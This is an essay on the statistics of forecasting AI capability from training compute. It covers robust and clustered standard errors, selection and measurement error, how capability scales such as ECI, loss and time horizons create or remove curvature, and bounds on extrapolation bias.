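Freedman's complaint about "the wrong parameter" applies directly to these standard errors, since a better standard error does not reduce bias. Knowing precisely how much b varies doesn't help a forecaster who wants the slope of μ(x) at some level of compute. King and Roberts (2015) develop a later form of the argument in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*. They write that if a model is wrong enough for the classical and robust standard errors to diverge, it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that everything else is unbiased.

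The usual reply is that the target is now β, and the sandwich estimator correctly measures the uncertainty about β. Szpiro, Rice and Lumley (2010), in *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator*, reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. They place a flexible prior on the whole curve and estimate the slope of the best line through it. In large samples, the uncertainty about that slope matches the sandwich estimate.

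Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the forecaster claims. Suppose the forecaster says, "Across this range, models with ten times the compute scored 10 points higher on a weighted average, give or take 1.7." That is a claim about β, and Freedman's objection doesn't apply to it. If the forecaster says, "The next tenfold increase will add 10 points, give or take 1.7," the claim is about the curve just beyond the data, where the true gain is 5. Freedman's objection is right about that claim, and no choice of standard error would correct the forecast.

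The forecaster also can't rely on a gap between the two standard errors to detect curvature. In the example, the curve produces almost no gap, while uneven noise would produce one even if the true relation were a straight line. Buja, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Models as Approximations*, found the same thing in a curved simulation that their critics had put forward, where the classical standard error was wrong by only 2%.

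Those critics, Davison, Koch and Koh, preferred to repair the model until any remaining defects were barely detectable. Buja and colleagues answer that a model can usually be repaired in many ways, and that the same analyst might have chosen a different repair on another sample. An interval that takes the final model as given leaves out this variation. The dispute is partly about how visible the defect is. In the example, the forecaster would often miss the curve, repair nothing and report a straight line.

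### What the models are a sample of

All these standard errors assume that the AI models are independent random draws from one population. Buja and colleagues admit in the same reply that this is a strong assumption when observations arrive as a time series. AI models are released in sequence, and developers copy what worked in the last round.

It isn't clear what population the models are sampled from. If the forecaster has every model released in a given period and wants only to describe those models, the fitted slope is the slope of the best line for that set and has no sampling error. A standard error makes sense only if the released models represent a larger population, such as the models that developers could have trained with the same methods and budgets but different data choices, staffing and luck.

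Abadie, Imbens and Zheng propose a middle course, which is to estimate the line that best approximates the true curve at the compute levels in the sample. New samples would have the same compute values but different noise, so the part of the variance due to nonlinearity disappears. In the example, this would lower the standard error from 0.83 to 0.79. Buja and colleagues object that observational data sets don't repeat their explanatory variables. For thirty models the choice makes little difference, but it could matter a great deal for a strongly curved relation with little noise.

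Under any of these definitions, the population contains no models at 10²⁷ FLOP. A prediction at that scale needs a separate interval that allows for the line being wrong.

### Families and developers

Models in the same family, such as Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.1-405B, share a developer, training data and methods. If those methods are unusually good, both models will score above the mean for their compute, so the second adds less information than an unrelated model would.

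The effect of this shared noise on the slope depends on how each family's models are spread across compute. Suppose the thirty models in the example form ten families of three neighbours in compute, and 60% of the noise variance is common to the family. The noise then gives the slope a standard deviation of 1.13 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.76 if the noise were independent across models. Thirty such models estimate the slope about as precisely as fourteen independent ones. If each family instead has a small, a medium and a large member, ten places apart in the ranking by compute, the standard deviation falls to 0.59, because the shared noise raises or lowers all three scores together and most of it cancels out of the slope.

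The ordinary sandwich and the pairs bootstrap miss both effects, because they treat every model as a separate draw. The cluster-robust version of the sandwich adds up the contributions within each family before squaring them:

SE(b)² = Σ over families [Σ within family (xᵢ − x̄) rᵢ]² / S².

The matching bootstrap resamples whole families. *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017) instead favours building the clustering and unequal variances into the model, for instance by giving each family its own offset from the line.

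Both remedies require a decision about what counts as a cluster. A developer's models share methods and staff, which is a reason to cluster by developer, but a few companies may then account for most of the data. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) warns that the conventional cluster-robust method can fail when some clusters are very large. It examined 31 recent articles in two leading economics journals that had used the method, and found potentially misleading inference in 77% of them. The paper suggests drawing repeated subsamples or giving large clusters less weight. Neither approach would be very reliable with only five or six developers.

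### Thirty models is a small sample

The sandwich formula relies on large-sample theory, and in small samples it tends to underestimate the slope's uncertainty because each model pulls the fitted line towards itself, which shrinks its residual. On average, noise at a model with leverage h contributes only (1 − h) times its true variance to the squared residual. The shortfall is about 13% for the end models in the example, which have the most weight in the formula's sum. Statistical packages offer corrected versions such as HC2, which divides each squared residual by 1 − h, and HC3, which divides by (1 − h)² and is more conservative.

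The sandwich is also a noisier estimate than the classical error because it depends mostly on a few models far from the centre. Hardin's *Small-sample adjustments to the sandwich estimate of variance* addresses users' complaint that software compares the result with a normal distribution as if the standard error were known exactly. Imbens and Kolesár recommend routinely using a correction by Bell and McCaffrey, which widens the reference distribution when the sandwich is effectively based on few observations. For the thirty models in the example, the correction gives about 15 degrees of freedom instead of 28, so the multiplier rises only from 2.05 to 2.13. The increase would be much larger with one giant model far to the right of the others, because the standard error would depend heavily on a single residual.

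### Which results get reported

Most models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and they are unlikely to be a random subset, since many developers choose not to publish it. If the decision to publish depends only on compute, leaving these models out changes the weights that determine the fitted slope but not the curve μ(x).

Selection by score is worse. Suppose developers publish results for models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP only if they beat the average for their level of compute, because weak small models attract little interest, but always report larger models. With normally distributed noise of 5 points, the published scores in the lower half of the range are about 4 points too high on average. The fitted slope settles at 8.5 instead of 10, no matter how many models are added to the database. If developers applied the same filter at every level of compute, the published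 scores would all shift up by the same amount on average and the slope would not change.

Forecasters also choose where the compute range starts, whether to drop models that score near chance, and whether to count two versions of one model once or twice. A confidence interval describes sampling variation for one fixed procedure. If the forecaster tried several procedures and kept the one with the neatest line, the interval is too narrow by an amount that nobody can calculate afterwards. Buja and colleagues suggest fixing the analysis before looking at the data, which also means accepting in advance that the chosen model may be a poor approximation.

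### Errors in the compute estimates

An error in a score adds to the noise and widens the interval. An error in compute does something more harmful, because it also flattens the line. If the recorded value is x + u, where the error u is independent of both the true compute and the score, then the slope that OLS aims at becomes

β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(u)).

This holds whether the relation is curved or straight, because β is defined by a covariance and independent errors don't change that covariance.

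Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates have a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way. If the errors are roughly normal on the log scale, that means a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude, which lowers the slope in the example from 10 to 9.4. If every estimate were as uncertain as the most speculative ones, which have a range of a factor of 31 either way, the slope would fall to 6.2. With 3,000 models and the most confident estimates, the 95% interval would run from about 9.2 to 9.6 and exclude the true β of 10. The slope falls further when the models span a narrower range of compute. Over two orders of magnitude instead of four, even the most confident estimates would lower it by a fifth.

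The formula applies when estimates scatter around the true values. If an analyst doesn't know how efficiently a developer used its chips and assumes a typical figure, the true values scatter around the estimate instead. Errors of this kind don't flatten a straight line, but a wrong assumption about one developer shifts all of its models together, so their errors are clustered. Public compute figures probably contain both kinds of error, so the real loss of slope should be somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

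## How the choice of capability scale creates or removes curvature

Errors in the compute estimates affect the horizontal axis. The capability scale on the vertical axis is partly a matter of choice, and changing it can make a curved relation straight or a straight one curved.

The invented example shows how easily this happens. Its curve, 40 + 10x − x², is the same as 65 − (5 − x)². Define a new capability scale by

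s = 5 − √(65 − score).

A mean score of 16 becomes −2, 40 becomes 0, and 56 becomes 2. On this scale the true mean rises by exactly one unit per tenfold increase in compute, up to the curve's peak at 10²⁸ FLOP, although nothing about the models has changed. The same rescaling works for any curve that keeps rising, because an analyst can relabel each score with the log compute at which the curve reaches it.

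Forecasters can't design a scale that makes the relation linear without knowing the curve in advance. In practice they choose from a few standard scales, each of which straightens a different kind of curve.

### Percentage scores and the logistic curve

A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling, so analysts often model it with a log-sigmoid law, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

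p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where m is the log compute at which the score reaches 50% and k sets the steepness. Its local slope is

p′(x) = k p (1 − p).

With k = 1, the slope is 25 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at a score of 50%, 16 at 80%, and less than 5 at 95%. Going from 50% to 80% takes 24 times as much compute, and going from 95% to 99% takes 45 times as much.

The middle of a logistic curve looks straight because the slope changes slowly there. The second derivative is k² p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero at 50%. For models spread evenly between 20% and 80%, the best-fitting line stays within 1.7 points of the curve, a gap that 5 points of noise would easily hide. But where that line reaches 100%, the curve is only at 90%.

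The logit, or log-odds, is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Applying it to the logistic curve gives

log[p / (1 − p)] = k(x − m),

which is exactly straight. Each tenfold step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^k. With k = 1 that is a factor of 2.7, whether the score goes from 50% to 73% or from 95% to 98%.

The transform works only if the analyst has the right floor and ceiling. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, the analyst must first rescale so that 25% counts as zero. A ceiling of 100% can also be wrong, because errors in a benchmark can hold even an excellent model below it, as Ho and colleagues point out.

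The logit can also increase curvature. In log-odds, the invented example's rises of 13, 11, 9 and 7 points become 0.76, 0.49, 0.37 and 0.28. The first rise is 2.7 times the last, compared with 1.9 times in points. This happens because most of the scores are below 50%, where the logit stretches differences more at lower scores.

### Loss and its floor

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and their loss measures how badly they do it. Lower is better. Researchers commonly describe the fall in loss with a power law plus a constant:

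L = E + A·C^(−α).

Here C is compute in FLOP, and A and α are positive constants. E is a constant floor that represents the unpredictability left in the text even for a perfect model. Earlier, E stood for an average.

If E were zero, the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute would be a straight line with slope −α. With a floor, differentiating gives

d log L / d log C = −α (L − E) / L.

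The factor (L − E)/L is the share of the loss that more compute can still remove. As it shrinks, the curve flattens. Take an invented case with E = 1.7, α = 0.15, and a loss of 2.7 at 10²¹ FLOP:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Log-log slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.70 | −0.056 |
| 10²³ | 2.20 | −0.034 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.95 | −0.019 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.83 | −0.010 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the removable part of the loss, L − E, by 29%, so log(L − E) against log compute is exactly straight. Progress appears to slow when measured by the total loss L, which falls by 11% in the first tenfold step but by only 4% in the step starting at 10²⁵ FLOP.

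Nobody observes E directly, so the analyst has to estimate it from the curve itself, and a small error brings the curvature back. If the analyst subtracts 1.6 instead of 1.7, the slope weakens from −0.136 at 10²¹ FLOP to −0.107 at 10²⁵. Subtracting 1.8 makes it steepen from −0.167 to −0.249 over the same range. An error of 0.1 in E can therefore make the same data appear to show falling or rising returns, depending on the direction of the error.

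OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and published OpenAI's own figures, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so it is another scale with its own curvature. The figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the initial text-prediction stage. Loss also depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artifact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but accepts is possible.

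### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units

A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. To merge many of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Its central equation is

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

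C_m is the model's capability (not its compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is unrelated to the exponent in the loss formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues started from the idea that scores rise in proportion to capability unless the test is far too easy or far too hard, and chose the S-curve as a smooth version of that relation. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

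The zero and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling both and halving the benchmark slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This choice doesn't affect whether capability is linear in compute, because shifting or stretching the vertical axis can't bend a straight line.

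Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities people care about need not be linear in ECI. Benchmark scores are not linear in ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

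On a given benchmark, equal gains in ECI add equal amounts to the log-odds of success. Ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever on the scale the gain occurs. The equal intervals therefore come from the logistic curve. If Epoch AI reported e^C instead of C and put a logarithm inside the equation to compensate, every predicted score would be the same, but a steady rise in ECI would become exponential. Only the assumption that every benchmark follows the same logistic shape rules out this rescaling.

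ECI has an advantage for studying compute because it is fitted only to benchmark scores, without data on compute or release dates. So if ECI turns out to be linear in log compute, that linearity was not built directly into the index.

### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the purpose was to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. The earlier method of Ho and colleagues used least squares, with a penalty on extreme values, to find one best value for each quantity. The new method keeps the logistic equation but produces a distribution of plausible values for each quantity, and Epoch AI publishes the mean with a 90% credible interval. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, so every other model's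 interval describes its position relative to them.

The noise model changed too. Plain least squares treats a 3-point miss as equally surprising at any score. In the revised version, the standard deviation of a score is

2σ_b √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level at 50%. Scores near 0% or 100% should scatter less, and now they do.

The uncertainty in a capability estimate is the noise in the score divided by the local slope of the curve, so a nearly perfect score, where the curve is flatter, reveals less about capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this uncertainty in a toy model of one of the FrontierMath tests. A score of 50% gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is about 5 times larger at 95%, as constant noise implies. Under Epoch AI's new formula it would be 2.3 times larger, so a score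 near the ceiling has more influence than it would under constant noise.

The logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI records perfect scores as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99% to one 22 points above it. The choice of cutoff could therefore matter, and Tim H (2026) criticizes the revised index for this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Perfect scores are most common among strong models on old tests, so a forecaster who regresses ECI on compute should check whether changing the cutoff moves the top of the curve.

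A more basic assumption is that one number can describe capability. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tested this in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The four-ability model predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability model, by about 1,000 ± 33 on the lab's measure of fit. The improvement may be smaller for AI models alone, because the data included humans, who easily solve some puzzles that AI models fail. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the lab had to add assumptions before most runs agreed, such as experts being at least as good as generalists at everything. Still, if abilities grow at different rates, the curvature of any single index depends on its mix of benchmarks. For example, adding coding tests while developers are concentrating on coding would bend the index upwards.

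### Time horizons and the way back from logarithms

METR's time horizon comes from a very similar equation. For each model, METR fits

probability of success = σ(κ (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a task takes a human, κ is a slope, and h is the horizon at a 50% success rate. The quantity that plays the part of capability is log h. Analysts normally fit trends to the logarithm as well, and then quote the answer in minutes or hours.

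The same progress can look very different on a linear scale and a logarithmic one. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that gain is larger than all previous progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight between one minute and 293 minutes.

ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that held across the whole scale, a steady gain of 10 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute would take the horizon from 1 hour to 4 hours, and then to 16. For the same models, a forecaster plotting ECI would report constant returns to each tenfold increase, while one plotting hours would report accelerating returns.

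Going back from logarithms to hours involves more than pressing the exponential key. Suppose two models with the same compute have horizons of 1 hour and 4 hours. The average of their logarithms converts back to 2 hours, but their average horizon is 2.5. A line fitted to log h estimates the mean of log h, and its exponential is lower than the mean of h whenever there is any scatter. If the noise in natural logarithms is normal with standard deviation s, then

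mean horizon = e^(mean of log h) × e^(s²/2).

The correction is 27% when a typical deviation is a factor of 2, and 83% when it is a factor of 3. Duan's *Smearing Estimate* (1983) avoids assuming normality by multiplying the prediction by the average of the exponentiated residuals, but this still requires the noise to be the same at every level of compute. If the scatter widened from a factor of 2 at the bottom of the range to a factor of 3 at the top, the mean horizon would grow by a factor 44% larger than the fitted line implies.

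When the noise in the logarithms is symmetric, the uncorrected figure is the median horizon. It is the right figure for a forecaster interested in a typical model, as long as it is labelled a median. Converting back from logarithms preserves medians and other percentiles, but not averages. The logit has the same problem. Scores of 50% and 98% average 74%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 87.5%.

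The scale also changes how much each model influences the OLS fit. When horizons are measured in hours, the few models with the longest horizons dominate the sum of squares, whereas on a log scale a 20% error counts about the same at one minute as at ten hours.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The best-known dispute about curvature and scales concerns sudden jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, where scores stayed near zero as compute grew and then climbed steeply.

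Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in capability came from the metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability q, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer, so the score is q¹⁰. As q improves from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%, so steady improvement per token looks like a sudden jump in the score. The logarithm of the score is 10 × log q, so a logarithmic vertical axis removes the jump.

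"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how the choice of metric affects the measured performance of GPT-3 models on arithmetic. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with scale. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics, exact match and a strict grading of multiple-choice questions. The researchers also produced artificial emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

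Wei replied that the harsh metric is often the one that matters. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has little use for 37, even though it is close. Later work found thresholds that smoother metrics don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted scores against loss instead of compute. On several benchmarks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that forecasting multiple-choice accuracy requires predicting how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the correct one.

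The choice of metric therefore explains many of the original jumps, but that doesn't make abilities predictable. A forecaster can know the next model's loss quite precisely and still not know what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, made the same complaint about OpenAI's loss chart, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

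### Whether capability has a right scale

There is a good argument that no vertical axis is the correct one for general capability. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order fits that evidence equally well, so the size of the gaps between models has to come from something else. In ECI, it comes from assuming that all benchmarks follow the same logistic shape, and there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should. Hours are real units with a real zero, but they measure how long humans take. If human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, an exponential trend in hours could be a linear trend in ability. Loss also has precise units, but it barely distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5.2.

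Temperature measurement once had a similar problem. The size of a degree varied slightly with the liquid in the thermometer, until thermodynamics supplied a scale that didn't depend on any liquid. AI has no comparable theory. On this view, asking whether general capability shows diminishing returns to compute is like asking whether a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 adds as much intelligence as a rise from 130 to 145.

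One argument for using a particular scale is that it predicts well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting log time horizon from their combined capability scores, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is decent evidence that the combined scale captures something single tests miss, but not that its intervals are the true ones, because exponentiating both scales would turn the straight line into a power law without losing any information.

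The other reply is that some scales measure things people care about directly. If a company wants software bugs fixed, the percentage that a model fixes is the right scale, even though it can't exceed 100%. This seems the stronger reply, but it doesn't extend to general capability. Someone can predict that models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will fix 60% of these bugs without having a theory of capability, but to claim that AI progress is slowing down, they need either a theory or a named scale.

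Some statements hold on every capability scale. If a new training method lets models reach with 10²⁴ FLOP the median score that used to take 10²⁵, it cuts the compute needed for that score by a factor of ten, whether the vertical axis shows percentages, log-odds or hours, because changing the scale changes only the vertical position of the points. For the same reason, if one developer's curve is twice as steep as another's where both reach a score of 40%, it is twice as steep there on any smooth scale. A sharp corner in a trend also remains after a smooth change of scale, although switching from one benchmark to another can create a new corner. But a smooth change of scale can create or remove gentle curvature, which is what the forecaster with thirty models is trying to judge.

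## How wrong the line becomes at larger compute

The curve in the example is mild, so the best linear approximation is never more than 2.67 points from the true mean within the range of the data. At 10²⁷ FLOP, however, the line is 14.7 points too high, at 78.7 points compared with a true mean of 64.

### Zero on average, but not at a chosen point

The nonlinearity η(x) averages zero over the population only because the line's errors in the middle of the range cancel those near the ends. They do not cancel at any single level of compute. Berk and colleagues stress that the error there does not disappear as the sample grows, because more models from the same range only estimate the same line more precisely.

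The line can still give useful predictions if future models come from the same population as past ones, with the same mix of compute. Berk and colleagues suggest adjusting the width of a band around the line until it contains 95% of the existing models, so that it will also contain about 95% of future ones. In the example, with plenty of data, the band extends about 10 points on either side of the line. It contains 95% of models in the middle of the range and 93% at the ends, which is close enough for most purposes. At 10²⁷ FLOP it would contain 18%. Models at that compute are outside the original population, and Berk and colleagues warn that predictions for data from a different source "may be wildly inaccurate".

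### The error for a quadratic curve

Suppose compute is spread evenly over a range with midpoint m and half-width h, and let u = x − m. Any quadratic mean can be written as

μ = A + Bu + cu².

Since u² averages h²/3 over the range, the same steps that gave the example's best line give slope B and height A + ch²/3 at the midpoint. Subtracting it from the curve leaves

η(x) = c[(x − m)² − h²/3].

In the example c = −1, m = 0 and h = 2:

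| Compute (FLOP) | Line | True mean | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (edge of the data) | 58.7 | 56 | 2.7 |
| 10²⁶ | 68.7 | 61 | 7.7 |
| 10²⁷ | 78.7 | 64 | 14.7 |

The error grows with the square of the distance from the midpoint of the data. At t half-widths from the midpoint, it is (3t² − 1)/2 times the error at the edge of the data. The target in the example is two half-widths from the midpoint, so the factor is 5.5, whatever the size of c. If the line is off by 1 point at the edge, which nobody would notice among thirty noisy models, it is off by 5.5 points at the target.

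Adding models can make the forecast worse. If the forecaster adds seven older models between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, at the same spacing, the standard deviation of the forecast at 10²⁷ FLOP falls from 3.2 points to 2.6, but its bias rises from 14.7 points to 18.2. Adding seven models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP instead would cut the bias to 10.2 points.

### Two intervals that miss

Statistical software offers two intervals for a point on the line. The confidence interval is for the line's height at x₀, and its standard error is

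s √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S),

where s is the residual standard deviation and S is the sum of squared distances from the average compute, as before. The prediction interval is for the score of one new model, so it adds that model's own noise:

s √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S).

Confidence and prediction intervals both widen with distance from the data because uncertainty in the slope matters more the further the line extends. They don't allow for the other risks of extrapolation, although the widening can make it look as if they do.

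For the thirty models, the expected 95% confidence interval at 10²⁷ FLOP is about 72 to 86, and the expected 95% prediction interval is about 66 to 91. The true mean, 64, is below both. Over many samples, the confidence interval would contain the true mean about 1% of the time, and the prediction interval would contain a new model's score about 37% of the time; both rates should be 95%.

With 3,000 models from the same range, the confidence interval shrinks to about 78 to 79.3 and the prediction interval to about 69 to 89. The prediction interval now contains a new model's score only 18% of the time, because the extra data have removed the sampling error that used to widen it.

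### A bound for curves of unknown shape

A real forecaster doesn't know that the mean is quadratic. A weaker assumption is that its second derivative never exceeds some number K in size, anywhere between the smallest model and the target. The second derivative is the change in the local slope per tenfold step, so K = 2 means that the gain from each tenfold increase in compute can differ from the previous gain by at most 2 points. With evenly spread compute, the line's error at any x outside the data is then at most

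(K/2)[(x − m)² − h²/3].

The proof uses convex curves, which never bend downwards. The gap between a curve and its best line averages zero and is uncorrelated with compute, so unless it is zero throughout the data, it must change sign there at least twice. A convex curve can cross a line at most twice, so outside the data it must lie on or above its best line. If μ″ stays between −K and K, both Kx²/2 − μ(x) and Kx²/2 + μ(x) are convex. Under OLS, the best line for a sum of two curves is the sum of their best lines, so outside the data the error for μ can't be larger in size than the error for Kx²/2, which the formula for quadratic curves gives.

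The example has K = 2 and bends at the full rate everywhere, so it reaches the bound of 14.7 exactly.

### Widening the interval

The simplest honest interval adds the largest possible bias to both ends of the ordinary one. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, point out that this is wider than necessary, because the line can't be too high and too low at once. Their interval is

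estimate ± cv(B/sd) × sd,

where sd is the estimate's standard deviation, B is its largest possible bias, and cv(t) is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and standard deviation 1. With no bias, cv is the familiar 1.96. Once B is larger than sd, the half-width is very nearly B + 1.645 sd.

Treating the noise level as known, the line through the thirty models gives these intervals for the mean at 10²⁷ FLOP:

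| K | Largest possible bias | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 to 85 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 70 to 88 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 66 to 91 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 59 to 99 |
| 4 | 29.3 | 44 to 113 |

The interval for K = 2 contains the true mean but is too wide to be of much use to most planners. At K = 4, the upper end of the interval is impossible if the score is a percentage.

Economists use the same method in regression discontinuity designs, which compare people just above and just below a cutoff such as an age limit. If the data record age only in whole years, there may be no observations at the cutoff. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016) covers the gap between the nearest observations and the cutoff with a line and a bound on the second derivative. *Optimized Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2017) notes that the quantity of interest is then only partially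 identified, meaning that even unlimited data would leave a range of answers. The gap in the AI forecast is much longer, at half the width of the data.

A closer parallel comes from studies that project a past trend forward to estimate what would have happened without a new policy. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, restrict how far the later trend can depart from the earlier one. In one version, a constant M limits the departure from a straight line, and M = 0 gives linear extrapolation (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). Another version assumes that later departures are no larger than the largest one observed earlier (*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, 2022).

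Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon (2020), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models*, recommend trying several bounds and reporting a breakdown value, the largest bound at which the finding still holds. Suppose the forecaster's finding is that models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP will average above 70 points. In the example, this finding holds only up to a bound of K ≈ 0.47. A reader who thinks the gain per tenfold step could change by a whole point from one step to the next should not accept it. The breakdown value seems the most useful number to report beside an extrapolated line, because the forecaster and reader don't have to agree on K.

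Knowing the direction of the bend also narrows the interval. If the forecaster can rule out an upward bend, the line can only be too high beyond the data, and the interval for K = 2 shrinks from 59–99 to 59–84. Ruling out an upward bend is a strong assumption on a scale such as hours of human work, where the returns to compute may well accelerate.

### Why the data can't supply K

One obstacle to estimating K from the thirty models is that K also has to hold at compute beyond their range. Three curves could all follow the example up to 10²⁵ FLOP and then differ. The first keeps bending as before and reaches 64 at 10²⁷ FLOP. The second straightens out, keeps its slope of 6, and reaches 68. The third levels off almost at once and stays near 56. All three would fit even unlimited data below 10²⁵ FLOP equally well.

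Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, make the general point that extrapolation is impossible without an extra assumption. In one of their simulations, OLS fits a linear and a nonlinear relation about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but it extrapolates well only for the linear one. They propose assuming that a chosen derivative of the curve is never more extreme outside the range of the data than inside it. Each point inside that range then gives limits on the curve's height at the target point, and they keep the tightest limits.

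The forecast depends on which derivative the forecaster assumes will stay within its observed range. In the example, the local slope ranges from 6 to 14 within the data. If it stays in that range, the mean at 10²⁷ FLOP must lie between 68 and 84. The true mean is lower, at 64, because the real slope keeps falling. If the second derivative instead stays within its observed range, which is the single value −2, the forecast is exactly 64. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and the forecaster can't tell from scores below 10²⁵ FLOP which one is right.

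Even within the range of the data, K is hard to measure. With thirty models, an estimate of a constant second derivative has a standard error of about 1.4, so a typical 95% interval would run from −4.9 to 0.9. That interval includes both a straight line and a bend more than twice as sharp as the real one. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) explains that data can set a lower limit on how wrong a model is but not an upper one. A visible bow in the residuals would rule out K = 0, but straight-looking residuals would not rule out K = 5, since the curve could bend sharply over a short stretch or after the last model.

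Armstrong and Kolesár prove that a forecaster gains almost nothing by starting with a cautious K and letting the data shrink it. In one standard problem, estimating a mean at a point when the slope is bounded, this shortens the interval by less than 5% on average if the interval must stay valid for every allowed curve, even when the true curve is perfectly flat. A method that produces much shorter intervals must fail for some of the allowed curves. Armstrong and colleagues do provide a lower confidence limit for K, which can show that a chosen K is too small.

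Another way to choose the size of the allowance is to tie it to the chance that a test would fail to detect the misspecification, as Bonhomme and Weidner (2018) do in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*. By this rule, a forecaster might allow any bend that a test on thirty models would detect no more than half the time, which gives K ≈ 2.9 and an interval of roughly 52 to 105. The rule is sensible for bends that run through the data, but it can't limit a bend that begins at 10²⁶ FLOP.

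Andrews and colleagues widen the interval when the model fits worse, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a bound. Their 95% guarantee is an average over possible misfits, which they assume are equally likely in every direction. Suppose the forecaster had unlimited data and put the example's models into four groups, each covering a tenfold range of compute. The line misses each group's average by 1 point, and the method gives an interval of about 67 to 90 at 10²⁷ FLOP, which still excludes 64. Using forty narrower groups would shrink the interval to 78.7 ± 1.4. A smooth curve violates the assumption about misfit, because the line's errors follow a regular pattern and keep growing outside the data.

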